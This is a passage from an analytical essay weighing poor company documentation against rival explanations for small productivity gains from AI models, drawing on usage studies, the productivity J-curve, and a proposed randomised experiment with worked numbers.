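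The success rate through the API also fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks that would take five hours or more. This could be because longer tasks are harder or because they need more information about the company.

A comparison within the Claude app suggests that task difficulty also affects success. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 61% of software requests and 78% of requests for help with everyday life. If information were all that mattered, the software requests should have had the higher success rate, because software is better documented. But they were also longer jobs, at an estimated 3.3 hours of human work compared with 1.8 hours for the everyday requests.

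Later in the year, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share of their work that AI could do at roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often described work that needs judgement and awareness of context. Reliance on tacit knowledge could explain the experienced workers' answers, but so could having harder jobs or overrating their own skills.

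### Rival explanations

Other causes could produce disappointing results even at a company with perfect documents and clear instructions. Each would leave somewhat different evidence:

| Possible main obstacle | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Poor documents and vague instructions | Gains rise after repairs, with the same model and staff |
| An unchanged organisation | The assistant works, but gains come only after jobs and approvals change |
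| Low use | Regular users gain a lot, and the total rises when others join them |
| Unreliable models | Errors continue with the right documents, and a better model removes them |
| Security, access rights and law | Companies delay or block even accurate systems |
| Poor choice of projects | The assistant works, but the task was worth little |
| Too little time | Gains grow with experience, even if the documents and model stay the same |

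Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, and reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) counts how often people mentioned different obstacles, including 49 mentions of too much AI output to review, 43 of employee resistance and 42 of the need for expert review and testing. A law firm's central team had built automations for people who hardly used them. An operations director at a hotel services company said that "the individual doesn't have the authority to change the work".

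Poor documents do not appear in the published counts. People may rarely have raised them, or the researchers may have put such complaints in another category. Poor documents could also add to the review burden by making each answer slower to check. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Anthropic chose the companies for variety and not to be representative, so the sample cannot show how common each obstacle is in the wider economy.

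Anthropic's experience shows that a company with good AI tools can still have too few reviewers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has built its work around AI and now produces more code per person and closes more sales per salesperson. Yet even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. That figure has more than one possible explanation, because an agent may be waiting for approval or for a fact that nobody wrote down.

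**Delayed returns.** The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology can make a company look less productive before it looks more productive. The company has to train staff and redesign its procedures to benefit from the technology. Productivity statistics count the hours this takes as an input but don't count the resulting know-how as an output, so measured productivity dips. It rises later, when the company benefits from know-how that the statistics never counted as an investment. The economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after its shape.

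Suppose the refund shop's 50 employees work 90,000 hours a year, and they spend 600 of those hours repairing documents instead of serving customers. Sales per hour fall by about 0.7% that year, so a survey taken then would show lower productivity. If the repairs then save 1,333 hours a year, and staff use that time to sell at the usual rate, sales per hour rise to about 1.5% above the original level.

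Kristina McElheran and her co-authors found a similar pattern in US Census data on manufacturers. Firms, especially older ones, became less productive at first after adopting industrial AI, but early adopters later grew faster. The data end in 2021, so they are better evidence about systems that predict or control factory processes than about models that read policy pages.

The J-curve explanation only partly conflicts with the documentation argument, because repairing documents is one of the investments it describes. If documents are the main obstacle, the shop should gain soon after repairing them, but if the organisation is the obstacle, the shop should gain little until it also changes who decides refunds and what the clerks do with their time. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, makes the comparison with electricity, which took decades to transform factories.

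Low use is a plausible cause of small gains, given the large differences between firms in how often staff opened Copilot and the resistance described in Anthropic's interviews. But low use can also result from poor documentation. If the assistant twice quotes the old 14-day limit to a clerk, the clerk has a good reason to stop asking it. Encouraging staff to use the assistant would help only if they had underestimated it.

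**Unreliable models.** Agents in AM-Bench failed nearly a quarter of their tasks even with complete instructions. Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Its January report discounted the time savings by Claude's success rate, which lowered the estimate to 1.0 point for API use. Failed tasks could therefore eliminate nearly half of the potential gain, although missing information probably caused some of the failures.

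Legal or security concerns lead some companies to stop a project before anyone discovers whether the documents are good enough. Peck quotes a consultant who says that companies halt work if they fear liability. Banks worry that an agent will use a customer's account to buy something the customer does not want. Regulation came up only four times in Anthropic's interviews, but all the companies interviewed already used Claude, so the sample leaves out any that the law or a security department had kept from using it. Access rights also overlap with documentation, since they can hide pages that already exist.

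**Poor choice of projects.** One executive at a dinner that Peck attended had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. According to AI Founders, the low-value uses in Anthropic's interviews included help with presentations and quick data queries, which didn't change how anyone worked. Better documents would make this help more accurate, but not much more valuable.

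Some deployments may struggle because people have had too little time to practice with the model. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or about 3 points more often when compared on the same kinds of task. They may have learned to write better instructions, which would support the argument about vague tasks. Or the people who found Claude useful may have stayed while others left.

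None of this evidence reliably ranks the obstacles. The closest to a direct comparison is Anthropic's survey of technical leaders, in which 42% named data access and quality as a challenge and 39% named managing change, a gap too small to call either the main obstacle. The interviews point more to problems with organisation and review, and they include systems that produced plenty of output but little value. There is good evidence that missing information causes wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that it is the main reason gains are small.

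### Whether better models will solve the problem

Models are improving quickly, and a better model could search more thoroughly, ask more useful questions and infer more from what it finds. Whether companies can just wait for one depends on where the missing information is.

| Where the information is | Example from the shop | What a better model can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
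| In a document that the search misses | The rule is under "goodwill credit" | Try other search terms | Little |
| In a document it may not open | The finance page | Recognise that it needs access | Someone grants permission |
| Implied by old records | Late parcels got extra time in past tickets | Infer the exception | Someone confirms that it is still the rule |
| In somebody's memory | The manager settled such cases by phone | Ask the manager | The manager answers |
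| Nowhere, because nobody has decided | Whether loyal customers get extra time | Point out the gap and suggest options | Someone with authority decides |

The argument that better models will help is strongest in the first row. In the tests with large document collections, poor searching caused many of the errors, and better agents can reduce those errors without changes to the documents. Models should also get better at drawing inferences from old records, provided the records contain the facts that explained each decision.

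It is weakest in the last row, where there is no fact for a model to find. If the owner allowed it, a model could set the rule for loyal customers itself, but it might choose one that the owner would have rejected.

When the information is in somebody's memory, a model has to ask for it, and answering takes up attention that is already scarce at Anthropic. Suppose the refund assistant asks the manager about 5% of 10,000 requests a year, and each answer takes five minutes. That adds up to about 42 hours a year, far less than the 600 hours of document repair. If the same 20 exceptions account for all the questions and the assistant records each answer, the manager spends less than two hours. But those records are documentation too, and the shop has to update them when its rules change.

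Better models may greatly reduce the work of documentation while still leaving companies to decide, approve and update their rules. A model also has to notice when it should ask, and agents in AM-Bench rarely did when a limit was missing. Developers could train models to ask in such cases, so this weakness may not last.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Well-documented companies probably gain more from AI, but a survey that found this would not show that the documents caused the gain, because good documents tend to go with good management. A company that keeps its policies up to date may also train its staff better, choose its projects more carefully and redesign jobs when it has to.

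A survey could link good documents to larger gains from AI even if the documents had no effect, because well-managed companies may both keep better documents and gain more from AI. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, the 100 well-managed ones gain 10% from AI and the other 100 gain 2%, whatever their documents are like. If 80 of the well-managed companies and 20 of the others have good documents, companies with good documents gain an average of 8.4% and those with poor documents gain 3.6%, a 4.8-point difference due entirely to management.

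Researchers can try to adjust for management quality, but they would have to measure it well, and keeping good records is part of what people mean by good management. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a company that has already profited from an assistant has more reason to pay for better documents.

The causes also multiply each other's effects, as the steps of production do in Kremer's O-ring theory. Appel and colleagues write that a task may need reasoning the model cannot manage, data the firm cannot reach or an approval that does not exist, and that any one of these can prevent adoption. Suppose an assistant would save the shop 1,000 hours a year if the documents were good and every clerk used it. Poor documents halve the saving, and so does low use, which leaves 250 hours. Repairing the documents adds 250 hours if use stays low, but 500 if every clerk already uses the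 assistant. The same is true of raising use. Neither cause is the main one, and the value of fixing either depends on whether the company has already fixed the other.

### An experiment that could separate them

A large company with many similar teams could test whether poor documents are the main obstacle by repairing them for a randomly chosen group of teams, while giving every team the same model and harness. Random assignment would spread good managers, motivated clerks and difficult customers roughly evenly between the groups, so a clear difference in results would come from the repairs.

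Some teams should work without the assistant, because better documents help people too. Suppose repairing the documents saves one minute per request for clerks without the assistant and eight minutes for clerks with it. The company can then attribute seven minutes to the combination of assistant and documents. Without the comparison teams, it would attribute all eight minutes to that combination.

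The company could test other explanations in the same experiment by making a separate random draw for each. One draw could give half of the teams a stronger model, another could give half of them clearer task instructions, and a third could give half of them the authority to change how they divide the work. Every team would then contribute to every comparison. The company could also see whether repairs matter less with the stronger model, as they should if better models are making the problem go away.

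The researchers would need to record the success rate, checking time, errors that get past the check and total time per request. If repairs raised the success rate but saved no time, the obstacle would be review or the way the company organised the work. The J-curve is a reason to keep measuring for a year or more, since the first months would include the disruption.

Such an experiment needs many teams. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. If all requests were independent, about 385 in each group would be enough. But requests handled by one team resemble each other, because the team shares a manager and a set of customers. If each team supplies 100 requests, and the correlation between those requests is 0.05, each group needs about 23 teams, and few companies have 46 teams that do the same work.

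Repaired pages could also reach the comparison teams, since staff share a wiki. The company could prevent this by giving the two groups' assistants separate search indexes, one with the old pages and one with the new. It might hesitate to leave known errors in place for a year, and it should not do so when the errors are serious. A firm that plans to repair everything can randomly choose the order in which teams get the repairs, then compare teams that have them with teams still waiting. Vendors that send engineers to large customers could do the same, because they cannot map every process at once.
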